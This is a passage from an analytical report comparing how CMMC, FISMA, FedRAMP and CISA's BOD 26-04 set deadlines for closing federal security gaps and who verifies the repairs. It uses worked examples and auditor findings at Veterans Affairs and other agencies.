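Gaps can also cluster in one area. Six of the nine requirements on activity logs are worth one point each, so a contractor could postpone all six and still score 104. It would still keep logs, but it might not find out if the logging stopped or if somebody had altered the records. Section 170.21 doesn't limit how many gaps may fall in the same area, and it gives an assessor no ground for refusing the status because of a dangerous combination.

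The cap on the total number of gaps indirectly limits the ways they can combine. Twenty-two gaps make 231 possible pairs, while the four gaps allowed at Level 3 make six. Most pairs are probably harmless, though, and a lower cap would exclude many contractors whose gaps are unrelated.

FedRAMP's new rules advise providers to consider how each vulnerability interacts with others they have already found, including those they have partly or fully mitigated. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the vendor Knox Systems, argue that this has become more urgent because the latest AI models can chain several low and moderate vulnerabilities into an attack with significant effects. But FedRAMP's advice applies to the provider's own evaluation. It recommends that agencies generally review only the overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated N3 or higher. If a provider rates two weaknesses N2 and overlooks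 how they combine, an agency that follows this recommendation will probably not examine either.

Unlike a CMMC assessor, an authorizing official under FISMA can refuse a system because of a combination of small gaps. But the official has to notice the combination, and OMB's form gives each weakness its own row and grade, with no column for related weaknesses. On a plan with several hundred entries, the missing screen lock and the unprotected logs could be many pages apart.

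## How long a gap may stay open

The deadline for closing a gap depends on what starts the countdown, how long it runs, who may extend it, and whether mitigation stops it. CMMC, FISMA and FedRAMP differ on all four points, so the same gap can have due dates months apart.

### CMMC: 180 days

A contractor's 180 days start on the date of its conditional status, which may be some time after the gap was found. Under section 170.21(b), which CustomsMobile reproduces, the closeout assessment has to fall within that period, so the contractor must implement the missing controls early enough to leave time for it.

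The Department of Defense's contracting rules contain the same limit. Under the subpart *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (CMMC), a conditional status is "current" only if it is no more than 180 days old. The department's 2025 amendment tells contracting officers not to award a contract to a firm without a current status.

Section 170.21 doesn't let anyone extend the period. The period also keeps running after a gap is mitigated, because the contractor has to meet each open requirement in full.

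A contractor has some control over when its 180 days start. If it knows about a gap, it can put off its assessment until the repair is nearly done. In the meantime it can't win a contract that requires the status, but it uses up none of the 180 days. The rule limits how long a contractor may hold provisional credit but not how long the gap may exist, so a control that has been missing since 2017 gets the same 180 days as one that has been missing for a month.

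The 180-day limit has remained in place through a large change to the program. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, which would have required outside assessments for applicable contracts from November 10. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department said that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defense work, and it gave a task force 60 days to review the program. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) explained that contracting staff had to remove requirements for outside assessments and for Level 3 from solicitations but could still require self-assessments at the two lower levels. On November 16, the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) still described the suspension as in force. It advised contractors that they could get a conditional status through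 a Level 2 self-assessment, with a closeout self-assessment due within 180 days.

### FISMA: the agency's own dates

Under FISMA, an agency chooses the completion date for each missing control. OMB's 2004 instructions set no deadline for repairs, even for a "significant deficiency". An agency that needs more time adds a revised date, as the benefits offices did with the screen lock.

The agency enters the completion date itself, so the limit is only as strict as the agency wants it to be. It can avoid having a delay on its record by entering a distant date instead of an ambitious one that it might miss. Mitigation doesn't close the entry, but an authorizing official may be more willing to accept a late date if some protection is in place in the meantime.

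### CISA's deadlines for software flaws

Agencies can't choose how long to leave one kind of weakness open. Under FISMA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. These directives don't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

CISA's earlier directives set nearly uniform limits. The 2019 directive allowed 15 days to fix flaws in internet-facing systems, according to the software company Automox. A 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers have already used. Agencies had 14 days to fix a listed flaw, or six months if it was older, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

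On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced both with directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), which bases the deadline on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give total or only partial control of the system. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for each catalogued flaw and many others, but each agency must answer the first itself. The table rearranges the 16 combinations that Netzer lists in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

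| System and flaw | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system, flaw in catalog | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days* | 14 days |
| Public system, flaw not in catalog | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal system, flaw in catalog | 3 days* | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internal system, flaw not in catalog | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

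*The agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that these are calendar days, so a three-day period that starts on a Friday ends on Monday. "Next upgrade" has no fixed date. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes the definition as the next time the system "receives a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild", so the flaw can stay indefinitely if nobody has scheduled one.

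Mitigation can change the deadline for repairing a flaw, but it doesn't remove the duty to repair it. Suppose a public system has a flaw that an attacker can exploit automatically to take total control, and the flaw isn't in the catalog. The agency has three days to fix it. If the agency disconnects the system from the internet, the bottom row of the table applies and the limit becomes 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, the limit drops back to three days and the agency must look for signs of a break-in.

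Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to begin meeting these limits, but CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order covering PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

Three days is much less time than organizations usually take to fix a flaw. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported, from a Verizon study cited by CISA officials, that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA's response is to ask for fast fixes to very few flaws. At one large agency it analyzed, about 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could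 wait for the next upgrade, but an agency with more public systems could have a much larger urgent group. CISA plans to reassess the limits every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

The directive doesn't apply to most of the gaps discussed so far, such as a missing screen lock or visitor log, because they aren't product flaws that a supplier can patch. CISA acknowledged that attackers inside a network often rely on weak settings and stolen passwords. It said agencies should address these by other means, such as stricter configurations and better multifactor login, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). An agency may therefore have three days to install a patch but no deadline for adding a missing control, even if the missing control poses the greater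 risk.

### FedRAMP's older limits

FedRAMP's older rules gave a cloud provider 30 days to fix a High finding, 90 days for a Moderate one and 180 days for a Low one. The deadlines ran from discovery, even if the provider had not written a plan. They varied with severity, unlike CMMC's single limit.

A provider that couldn't meet the date could file a deviation request, asking for a lower rating or an exception, or arguing that the finding was a false positive. A lower rating meant a later deadline. A provider that found a High weakness on March 1 had until March 31 to fix it. If the provider mitigated the weakness and somebody else agreed to lower the rating to Moderate, the deadline moved back 60 days, to May 30.

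### FedRAMP's 2026 limits

The 2026 rules replace the three periods with a table. The deadline depends on the provider's N1 to N5 rating of the vulnerability, on its judgments about exploitability and internet access, and on the service's certification class. Each cell below gives FedRAMP's limits for Classes B, C and D, in that order. Class A has the same limits as Class B.

| Effect on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
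|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 4 days / 2 days / 12 hours | 8 / 4 / 1 days | 32 / 16 / 8 days |
| N4 | 8 / 4 / 2 days | 32 / 8 / 8 days | 64 / 64 / 32 days |
| N3 | 32 / 16 / 8 days | 64 / 32 / 16 days | 192 / 128 / 64 days |
| N2 | 96 / 48 / 24 days | 160 / 128 / 96 days | 192 / 192 / 192 days |

N1 vulnerabilities have no deadline. Providers should deal with them during routine operations, as they see fit.

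The time limit starts when the provider evaluates the vulnerability, which may be some time after detection. The rules require prompt evaluation, but the limits in the table don't include the time before it, so a provider that evaluates slowly gets a later deadline. Detection can take time too. Class D providers should check the parts of a service that are likely to drift from their intended settings at least every 7 days, while Class B providers should check them every month. A setting changed by mistake could go unnoticed for weeks before the 12-hour or 192-day period begins.

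A provider can meet the limit by partially mitigating a vulnerability, as long as this reduces the effect on agencies to a lower rating. Suppose a Class D provider has an N5 vulnerability that attackers can reach and are likely to exploit. Within 12 hours it blocks the most damaging form of attack, and the rating falls to N4. The table allows two days for N4, eight for N3 and 24 for N2. The rule doesn't make clear whether each new evaluation restarts the time limit. If it does, the provider can take up to 34.5 days to reach N1. After that, there is no due date for fixing the remaining weakness.

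Under the rules, providers "MUST" respond to vulnerabilities promptly and persistently, but they "SHOULD" do so within the times in the table. In technical standards, "should" usually allows an exception for a good reason. A provider with a good reason for taking 20 days over a 16-day item may therefore still be following the rules, but a provider that does nothing for 16 days is breaking them. FedRAMP nevertheless calls the times maximums and tells providers to work much faster.

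In notice NTC-0014 of June 16, 2026, FedRAMP (2026) stated that any provider following its rules would also meet the timelines in BOD 26-04, and that CISA had confirmed that the rules offer at least as much protection. The deadlines in the two tables sometimes differ. For a flaw outside the catalog that lets an attacker automatically take total control of a public system, CISA allows three days. FedRAMP gives a Class B provider four days if the provider rates the same flaw N5 and eight if it rates it N4, and a partial mitigation may be enough. FedRAMP explains that full repair is no longer urgent once a provider has mitigated a flaw to the point that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. For flaws in the catalog, it recommends a complete repair by CISA's due date even if the provider has fully mitigated them.

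The notice also set December 7, 2026 as the adoption date and moved the end of the grace period from January 1, 2028 to March 7, 2027. The new dates apply to existing services as well as new applicants. During the grace period, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice of it. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still isn't ready. A plan of action can therefore delay a provider's adoption of the rules on how fast it must fix things by only three months.

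### One weakness on three calendars

Suppose three organizations, a defense contractor, a federal agency and a Class C cloud provider, each discover on Monday, January 11, 2027 that their system administrators can alter or delete the activity logs. The full repair is a separate log server that the administrators can't change. Each organization has to buy the server, wait for delivery, install it and test it, and each finishes on August 20. Starting on January 25, each also copies its logs every night to a disk that the administrators can't reach. An administrator could still erase the current day's records.

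The contractor finds the gap in a self-assessment. The gap is worth one point, so it can go on a plan. The contractor completes the rest of the assessment, gets a conditional status dated January 29, and has until July 28 to complete a closeout assessment. The nightly copies don't help, because the requirement is still unmet. On July 28 the server is in the building but not yet working, so the conditional status lapses 23 days before the repair is finished.

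If the contractor had waited to complete its assessment and received its status on March 1, the period would have run until August 28. The same repair would then have been on time, with eight days left for the closeout, even though the logs would have been open to tampering for just as long.

In January the agency enters the gap in its plan of action with a completion date of June 30. In May the supplier warns of a delay, and the agency adds a revised date of August 20. It reports the entry as late, and the system keeps running under its authorization. CISA's directive doesn't apply, because the weakness is in how the agency set up its system, not in a product. If the agency had entered August 20 as the original completion date, it would have finished on time.

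Under FedRAMP's older rules, the cloud provider would have had until April 11 if the finding was Moderate. It could have cited the nightly copies to request a Low rating, which would have moved the deadline to July 10. Without a further exception, it would have missed either deadline.

Under the 2026 rules, the provider evaluates the vulnerability on January 15 and rates it N3. It judges that somebody is likely to exploit the vulnerability, but not from the internet, so it has 32 days, until February 16. When the nightly copies begin on January 25, the provider lowers the rating to N2, meeting its first deadline three weeks early. If the clock restarts then, it has another 128 days, until June 2. In May, the provider removes the power to delete logs from all but two administrators and lowers the rating to N1, which leaves it with no deadline for the server.

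| Regime | Clock starts | First due date | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | January 29, conditional status | July 28 | Repair finishes 23 days late |
| FISMA | January 11, when the agency records the gap | June 30, chosen by the agency | Repair finishes 51 days late; agency revises the date |
| FedRAMP, older rules | January 11, discovery | April 11 if Moderate, July 10 if lowered to Low | Repair finishes 131 or 41 days late |
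| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | January 15, evaluation | February 16 | Nightly copies meet the deadline on January 25 |

All three organizations do the same work on the same days, but only the contractor loses its provisional credit, and only the cloud provider benefits from the copies it started making in January.

### Repairs that need a purchase or a redesign

The contractor in this example could reasonably complain that CMMC gives a firm that has to buy and install a server the same 180 days as a firm that has to change a setting. The Law360 article made a similar complaint about the proposed rule, warning that the time "will go by fast". The encryption exception is the hardest case because a contractor whose product lacks federal validation may have to replace it throughout its network or wait for the supplier to get it validated, a process the contractor can't speed up.

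The limit is also longer than small fixes require. A contractor can leave a screen lock switched off for five months without penalty if it passes the closeout assessment in the sixth.

The Pentagon has some good reasons to keep a single time limit. Contracting officers don't see individual gaps, so they couldn't judge whether a particular repair should get a year. A contractor that could argue for more time would have a reason to describe every repair as a redesign. The start date also makes the limit easier to meet, since a firm can order the server before its assessment. This helps less when a firm discovers the gap during the assessment, with a contract award a few weeks away. The firm can then take the conditional status and risk running out of time, or wait and lose the contract.

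Deadlines based on severity have a different weakness, which is that dangerous gaps can take a long time to fix. CISA's three-day limit is feasible mainly because it applies to flaws for which a supplier has already written a patch. Nobody could build a new log server or redesign a network in three days. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a copy of an alert by the law firm Wiley, still called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It noted that the directive doesn't address flaws with no patch, and that agencies with severe difficulty installing a particular patch should contact CISA. Carpenter expects large organizations to struggle to install patches within three days, especially if a committee has to approve each change.

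FedRAMP's 2026 table deals with this by setting a deadline for reducing the risk and letting the provider decide how. This suits long projects. The provider in the example had a strong reason to start the nightly copies in January, while the contractor had none beyond its own prudence. But the approach depends on the provider's own ratings, and it can remove the pressure to finish. A provider that has reached N1 with a temporary measure may decide that the server is no longer worth buying. That does little harm if the rating is right, but if the provider has underestimated what an administrator can do in a day, the gap stays open with no set date for another review.

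A rule could set a short deadline for mitigating a gap, based on the danger, and a longer one for repairing it, based on the work involved. The older FedRAMP process came close to this, since a provider could reduce the risk, get a lower rating and still have a date for the full repair. The longer deadline is hard to set without relying entirely on the organization that has to do the repair. OMB's form has included a column for interim steps since 2001, which partly addresses this problem. Dates for ordering and receiving the server would show by March whether the contractor was waiting for a supplier or hadn't started. CMMC's definition of a plan of action also includes milestones, but the 180-day rule doesn't depend on them. A contractor that placed its order in the first week has the same deadline as one that forgot until June, and neither can get an extension.

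## Who confirms that a gap is closed

An organization that marks a gap as closed may be claiming up to three things: that it did the planned work, that the control now works, and that somebody independent checked. It can do all the planned work and still have a control that doesn't work.

A contractor can complete the work in its plan and document it accurately, yet leave the gap open. Suppose the contractor whose administrators could alter or delete the activity logs has its technicians install the new log server, connect every machine to it, and file the invoice with a screenshot of the settings. If the company's network automatically gives every administrator full rights over any server that joins it, the administrators can delete records on the new server just as they could on the old machines.

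To check whether ordinary administrators can still delete records, somebody has to log in as one and try. The technician who built the server could do this, but he might use an account whose rights he has already removed, or skip the test because he is sure of the result. An outsider who picks the account is more likely to find a fault.

Attackers look for installed equipment that is badly set up. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, described a July 2026 warning from US agencies and 15 foreign partner agencies that Russian attackers were targeting poorly configured routers in the defense industry and elsewhere.

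### The CMMC closeout assessment

Under section 170.21(b), a closeout assessment covers only the requirements that the first assessment found "not met". Who performs it depends on the kind of status the contractor wants.

| Status | Who performs the closeout | Can new solicitations require this status since July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessed | The contractor | Yes |
| Level 2, certified | An accredited outside firm that the contractor hires | No |
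| Level 3 | The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the Pentagon | No |

The Department of War says a contractor that checks its own repairs must do so "in the same manner as the initial self-assessment". The contractor therefore has to test the log server as thoroughly as an outsider would, although nobody routinely observes the test.

An outside assessor can finalize a closeout result only once in the program's assessment database, according to the U.S. Department of War. If even one requirement is still unmet, the conditional status ends and the contractor needs a new assessment. The department's explanation doesn't mention closeouts that contractors perform themselves, whose results go into the Supplier Performance Risk System. A self-assessing contractor that finds its log server fails the test can presumably fix the server and test again before entering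 a result.

The narrow scope keeps the closeout short. At Level 2 the assessor checks at most 22 requirements instead of 110. But the repair can create new gaps. The log server also needs patches, scanning and limits on who can log in, and an assessor who checks only the logging requirement might not notice if these are missing. The Pentagon relies on the contractor's annual affirmation for everything outside the closeout until the next full assessment.

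### Cloud services and federal agencies

An independent firm normally tests a cloud service before FedRAMP certifies it, but the provider reports on its own repairs afterward. The 2026 rules advise agencies to review mainly the serious vulnerabilities that are overdue or accepted. If the provider reports on time that it has fixed a serious vulnerability, its customers have little reason to examine the repair before an independent assessor next tests the service. They still have a record they can question, while a defense contractor's customers can't see its individual gaps.

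The people who fix a weakness at an agency may also be the ones who confirm the fix. Daniels's 2001 instructions allowed an agency to enter "completed" only after it had tested the fix, but they didn't require a tester from another office. At the benefits offices, the person who tested whether idle machines locked could have worked for the branch that installed the lock. An authorizing official can require an outside tester, and may want one for a dangerous weakness. The inspector general is independent but tests only some of the agency's systems each year. Most closures therefore rely on the agency's own report, and auditors have found some with no supporting evidence.

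### The 2026 suspension

CMMC was supposed to make outside checks routine for contractors with sensitive information. The Pentagon planned to introduce it in four phases. The first relied mainly on self-assessments, although by March some Navy, Air Force and Army Corps of Engineers solicitations already used a mix of self-assessments and outside assessments, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record of the program kept by the compliance vendor Secureframe. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments a general requirement from November 10, 2026.

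The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, and put the later phases on hold. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts, but to change existing contracts only at the next option period or scheduled modification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* that some contractors would therefore have to keep meeting the old requirements until then.

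Self-assessments continued under the suspension. The Department of War's press release, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said the department would also continue "select government-led assessments". Contractors still had to implement the 110 requirements and keep their plans of action, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

On September 3, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued a class deviation, a formal instruction to depart from the procurement regulations for a category of contracts. MeriTalk reported that it required contracting officers to remove outside assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts, turning a temporary pause into a binding acquisition instruction.

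Contractors can still hire an outside assessor, and some of their customers want them to. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions told its suppliers to send proof of certification by July 30. Secureframe noted that the July memo didn't require prime contractors to drop their own demands. Lockheed Martin is less demanding and excuses suppliers from its risk survey if they report a Level 2 status, whether they assessed themselves or an outsider did.

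MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) described a survey from that summer in which 78.2 percent of respondents already had an outside certification or were still working toward certification. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent hadn't decided. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, and the firms that responded may be keener on certification than most.

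### The task force's report

The task force reviewing the program asked industry seven questions, five of them about cost and administrative burden. It also asked for views on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government.

The task force received about 1,100 responses, and Davies said in September that more than half favored putting CMMC on hold and reforming it in some way. The task force had asked mostly about burdens, and the companies that bear them had the most reason to reply, so the responses don't show that outside checks fail.

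Davies promised in July to make the report public, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems.

Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, testified at a House hearing on November 18 that the task force considered clearer marking of sensitive information the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, MeriTalk reported. Inconsistent marking can lead a company to secure a whole package of data, and every system that handles it, when only a small part of it needs protection.

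If fewer companies needed an assessment, the available assessors could cover a larger share of those that did. But marking can help only to a limited extent. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, told the same hearing that nobody can remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing without also removing details a supplier needs.

It is unclear whether the task force proposed any change to plans of action. The existing rules still applied in mid-November, and the Pentagon would have to amend its regulations to change them permanently.

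### The dispute over independent checking

The Pentagon attributes the suspension to cost and a shortage of assessors. It cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small firm $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. By these estimates, dropping the outside assessor saves the firm about $205,000, or 35 percent.

Other estimates are lower but count different things. Lattie's company received a quote of just under $200,000, which covered preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes the company needed to pass. PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* put the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000. PreVeil sells compliance software, so it has an interest in where companies think their money goes. But if its figure is roughly right, most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting them, which self-assessing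 firms also have to do.

The shortage of assessors is easier to demonstrate. In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO urged the Pentagon in March to address outside factors that could delay the program. Smith (2026) reported in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* that the main one was whether there would be enough certified assessors for the roughly 80,000 contractors that needed a Level 2 certification.

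The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms, had authorized 92 of them by December 2025 and 103 by March 2026. Each contractor needs an assessment every three years, so each of the 103 firms would have to complete about 259 a year, or five a week. By March, the firms had issued 1,074 certifications in all.

Closeouts add to assessors' work. A contractor whose log server works would still lose its conditional status if it couldn't get an assessor to finalize the closeout within 180 days. Self-checking removes that risk. But a closeout is a much smaller job than a full assessment, so the shortage of assessors is a better reason to suspend full assessments than to let every contractor confirm its own repairs.

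Davies also questioned what the assessments achieve. She told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at one point in time. That is true, but it is also true of a self-assessment. Her criticism is a reason to test more often or to test different things, but it is no reason to prefer that contractors test themselves.

The argument for outside checks is that contractors' reports about themselves have often been unreliable. In 2019 the inspector general found that contractors applied safeguards inconsistently, which helped prompt CMMC. More recently, the Pentagon's assessment center gave LOGZONE, an Alabama firm with two Navy contracts, a score of minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110, according to Secureframe.

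In November, two other contractors settled federal allegations that included inaccurate assessments and failure to carry out corrective plans, as Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reported. These are only cases the government pursued, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Two surveys from August suggest that exaggeration may not be deliberate. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported that contractors had become more confident of their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. Both surveys came from companies in the compliance business, Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Still, a firm can sincerely believe that its log server protects records from deletion if nobody has tried to delete one.

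The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to keep outside assessment, on which its own role depends, but to cut unnecessary cost, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. PreVeil would keep outside assessors for larger companies and let small companies assess themselves, as long as the small companies keep evidence that others can audit and face real consequences for false statements. If a contractor recorded each test, with its date and the account used, a government assessor could at least reconstruct later what the contractor had checked.

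Senators have proposed paying for the assessments instead. Their defense bill, which failed a procedural vote in July, would give small firms grants of up to $100,000 each from a total of $50 million. That would fund only 500 grants at the maximum amount, compared with 80,000 contractors, and the bill wouldn't directly add any assessors.

Elsewhere the government is moving toward self-reporting. A rule that federal procurement officials proposed again in June would extend protections for sensitive information to nearly all federal contractors. According to Secureframe, the government would rely on contractors' own attestations and ordinary contract administration, with no outside assessments.

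### What a self-checked conditional status is worth

A conditional status that a contractor awards itself still has some value. The contractor has to test itself, claim a passing score, and have a senior official sign an affirmation, and it risks a fraud claim if the affirmation is knowingly false. The status also expires. A contractor that admits to several gaps gives some evidence of honesty, since it could have given itself the full 110 points.

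As the deadline approaches, a contractor that assesses itself has more reason to report a gap as closed when it isn't. In the earlier example, the contractor had until July 28 to close the logging gap, and on that day the server was in the building but not yet working. An outside assessor would have recorded the requirement as unmet. In a self-assessment, the contractor has to record that itself, knowing that it will lose its status and perhaps a contract. If it enters "met" instead, the entry will be false for only 23 days.

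The Pentagon could catch the false entry if it happened to pick this contractor for a government-led assessment during those days, or if an employee reported it. Otherwise the contracting officer would see the same final status as if the server had been working on time. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) concluded that enforcement now rests "more heavily, not less" on the accuracy of self-assessments.

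A buyer can therefore treat a self-checked conditional status as the contractor's signed promise to close the gap by a deadline, and the final status as the contractor's own statement that it did so. Neither gives the buyer independent evidence that the control works.

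## What auditors found about late and never-closed plans

Federal auditors have found late repairs or badly kept plans of action at most agencies whose plans they examined. In fiscal 2018, 13 of 16 agencies had deficiencies in handling their plans. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), two of the most severe weaknesses were still open in July 2025, 17 to 21 months after outside testers reported them, although VA's own limit was 60 days. VA had fixed 86 percent of the testers' findings by then.

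### Four ways a plan can fail

A plan can be overdue, repeatedly given new deadlines, closed without evidence, or never opened. The table illustrates each failure with the earlier example of the missing screen lock at the benefits offices.

| Failure | At the benefits offices | What a reader of the plan sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue | June 30 passes and the workstations still don't lock | A late entry |
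| Repeatedly re-dated | The support branch moves the date to September, then to December, then to March | A date in the future, and the earlier delays only if the branch kept the old dates |
| Closed without evidence | The branch enters "completed" but has no record of a test | A finished repair |
| Never opened | An assessor reports the missing lock and nobody enters it in the plan | Nothing |

An auditor can count overdue entries by reading the plan. To find a false closure, the auditor has to ask for the test record or repeat the test. To find a missing entry, the auditor has to compare the plan with earlier assessments or scan the machines. An agency's published number of overdue plans therefore leaves out false closures and missing entries, which are harder to find.

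### Federal agencies as a group

The figure of 13 agencies comes from GAO's *Agencies and OMB Need to Strengthen Policies and Practices* (2019). GAO grouped major civilian agencies by whether they had many, a medium number of, or few computer systems, and randomly picked four from each group. It added four small agencies, such as the Presidio Trust, and then sorted the deficiencies that inspectors general and its own auditors had reported for fiscal 2018.

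Seven of the 13 agencies did not adequately document their plans or track their status. Five had no effective process for fixing vulnerabilities on time. One did not look for the root causes of its deficiencies, which it needed to know to address the biggest risks first. GAO counted each agency under only one of these problems, so some of the seven with poor records may also have been late in fixing vulnerabilities. GAO warned that its sample of 16 was too small to support conclusions about other agencies.

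Later government-wide reviews contain less about plans of action. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) used inspectors general's reports on 23 civilian agencies. The inspectors general rated the security programs of six agencies effective in fiscal 2017, six in 2018, five in 2019 and seven in 2020. They score each main function of a program from Level 1 ("ad hoc") to Level 5 ("optimized"), and Level 4 or higher counts as effective.

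Plans of action were part of the Identify function, along with equipment inventories and risk assessments. In fiscal 2020, 18 of the 23 agencies scored below Level 4 on Identify. An agency could score low because its equipment inventory was incomplete, so the scores don't show how many agencies had late plans.

Inspectors general also applied the scale differently. The Environmental Protection Agency scored Level 3 on all five functions, and its inspector general rated the program effective. The Justice Department scored Level 4 on two functions and Level 3 on the other three, but its inspector general rated the program not effective. OMB encouraged inspectors general to require Level 4 on at least three functions but left the final rating to them. GAO recommended clearer guidance and a more precise scale. OMB did not agree, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility.

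The 2022 review also cited an earlier review of FedRAMP, in which GAO examined how four agencies authorized cloud services. The agencies did not consistently complete key parts of the process, such as putting the required information in remedial action plans. By March 2022, OMB and the agencies had carried out only five of the earlier review's 25 recommendations.

For fiscal 2025, inspectors general used OMB's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) and had to evaluate a core group of measures every year and the rest over a two-year cycle. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined systems from five divisions and rated the department's program "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance*. The department fell short of Level 4 in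 all six functions then in use. Six years of the same rating suggest that the department has been slow to fix its program as a whole, but they don't show how individual plans fared.

### Overdue repairs at Veterans Affairs

The VA findings are more useful because they include individual systems, severities and dates. In 2022 Congress required VA to hire an outside organization to test five systems whose failure could severely harm its work. VA chose MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, which reported 442 findings between September 2023 and February 2024. MITRE rated 29 as high-risk, 155 as moderate and 258 as low.

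In October 2024 VA sent Congress a plan with a completion date for each system. GAO's *Independent Assessment and VA Response Generally Met Requirements* (2025) covers the repairs up to July 2025.

| System | Findings | VA's planned date | Fixed by July 2025 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | December 31, 2025 | 96 | 11 |
| 2 | 65 | January 2, 2028 | 33 | 32 |
| 3 | 107 | March 30, 2025 | 107 | 0 |
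| 4 | 56 | January 31, 2025 | 47 | 9 |
| 5 | 107 | December 31, 2024 | 96 | 11 |

VA had completed all the repairs on System 3 but missed its planned dates for Systems 4 and 5. Together, the three systems had 270 findings, and 20 were still open after the planned date. One was high-risk, eight were moderate and 11 were low.

The count is different under VA's general policy, which allows 60 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability and 90 days for a moderate one. Each system's owner sets the limit for low-risk ones. The 22 high- and moderate-risk vulnerabilities still open in July 2025 (two high, 20 moderate) were all past these limits, because MITRE had delivered its last report 17 months earlier.

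Nine of the 22 were in System 2, whose planned date was January 2028. They were late under the policy and on schedule under the plan. VA's policy allows for this, since it requires an approved plan of action, with an estimated date, for any repair that will miss the normal limit. A plan can therefore turn a 90-day limit into one of nearly four years without anyone recording the repair as overdue. (The 2028 date covers all 65 findings in the system, so VA may have intended to fix some of them much sooner.)

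VA had fixed 27 of the 29 high-risk vulnerabilities, including all ten in System 3. But in System 4, seven of the nine remaining vulnerabilities were high- or moderate-risk. A department that fixed its easiest problems first could report a high completion rate while more serious weaknesses stayed open.

In a separate inspection, VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) again found overdue repairs. Staff had not fixed multiple critical and high-severity vulnerabilities within VA's time frames (VA OIG, February 2026). The inspectors made six recommendations and said they would close them when VA provided evidence of progress.

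### Dates that moved and dates that didn't

MITRE also examined VA's security program as a whole and criticized 11 areas of it. VA listed 55 actions in response and had completed 20 by July 2025.

GAO reported that VA had delayed work in three areas. In October 2024, VA expected to finish its work on medical devices by the end of September 2025, but nine months later it expected to finish in May 2027. It also moved the completion of its work on cyber protection from June 2025 to fiscal 2026, and on response and recovery from September 2025 to fiscal 2026. GAO's published dates show a fourth delay, in cyber detection, from September 2025 to September 2026.

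These comparisons show that VA changed its dates, but not how many times. VA could have moved the medical device date once or five times between the two reports. To find out, an auditor would need each entry's history, which OMB's form was designed to preserve.

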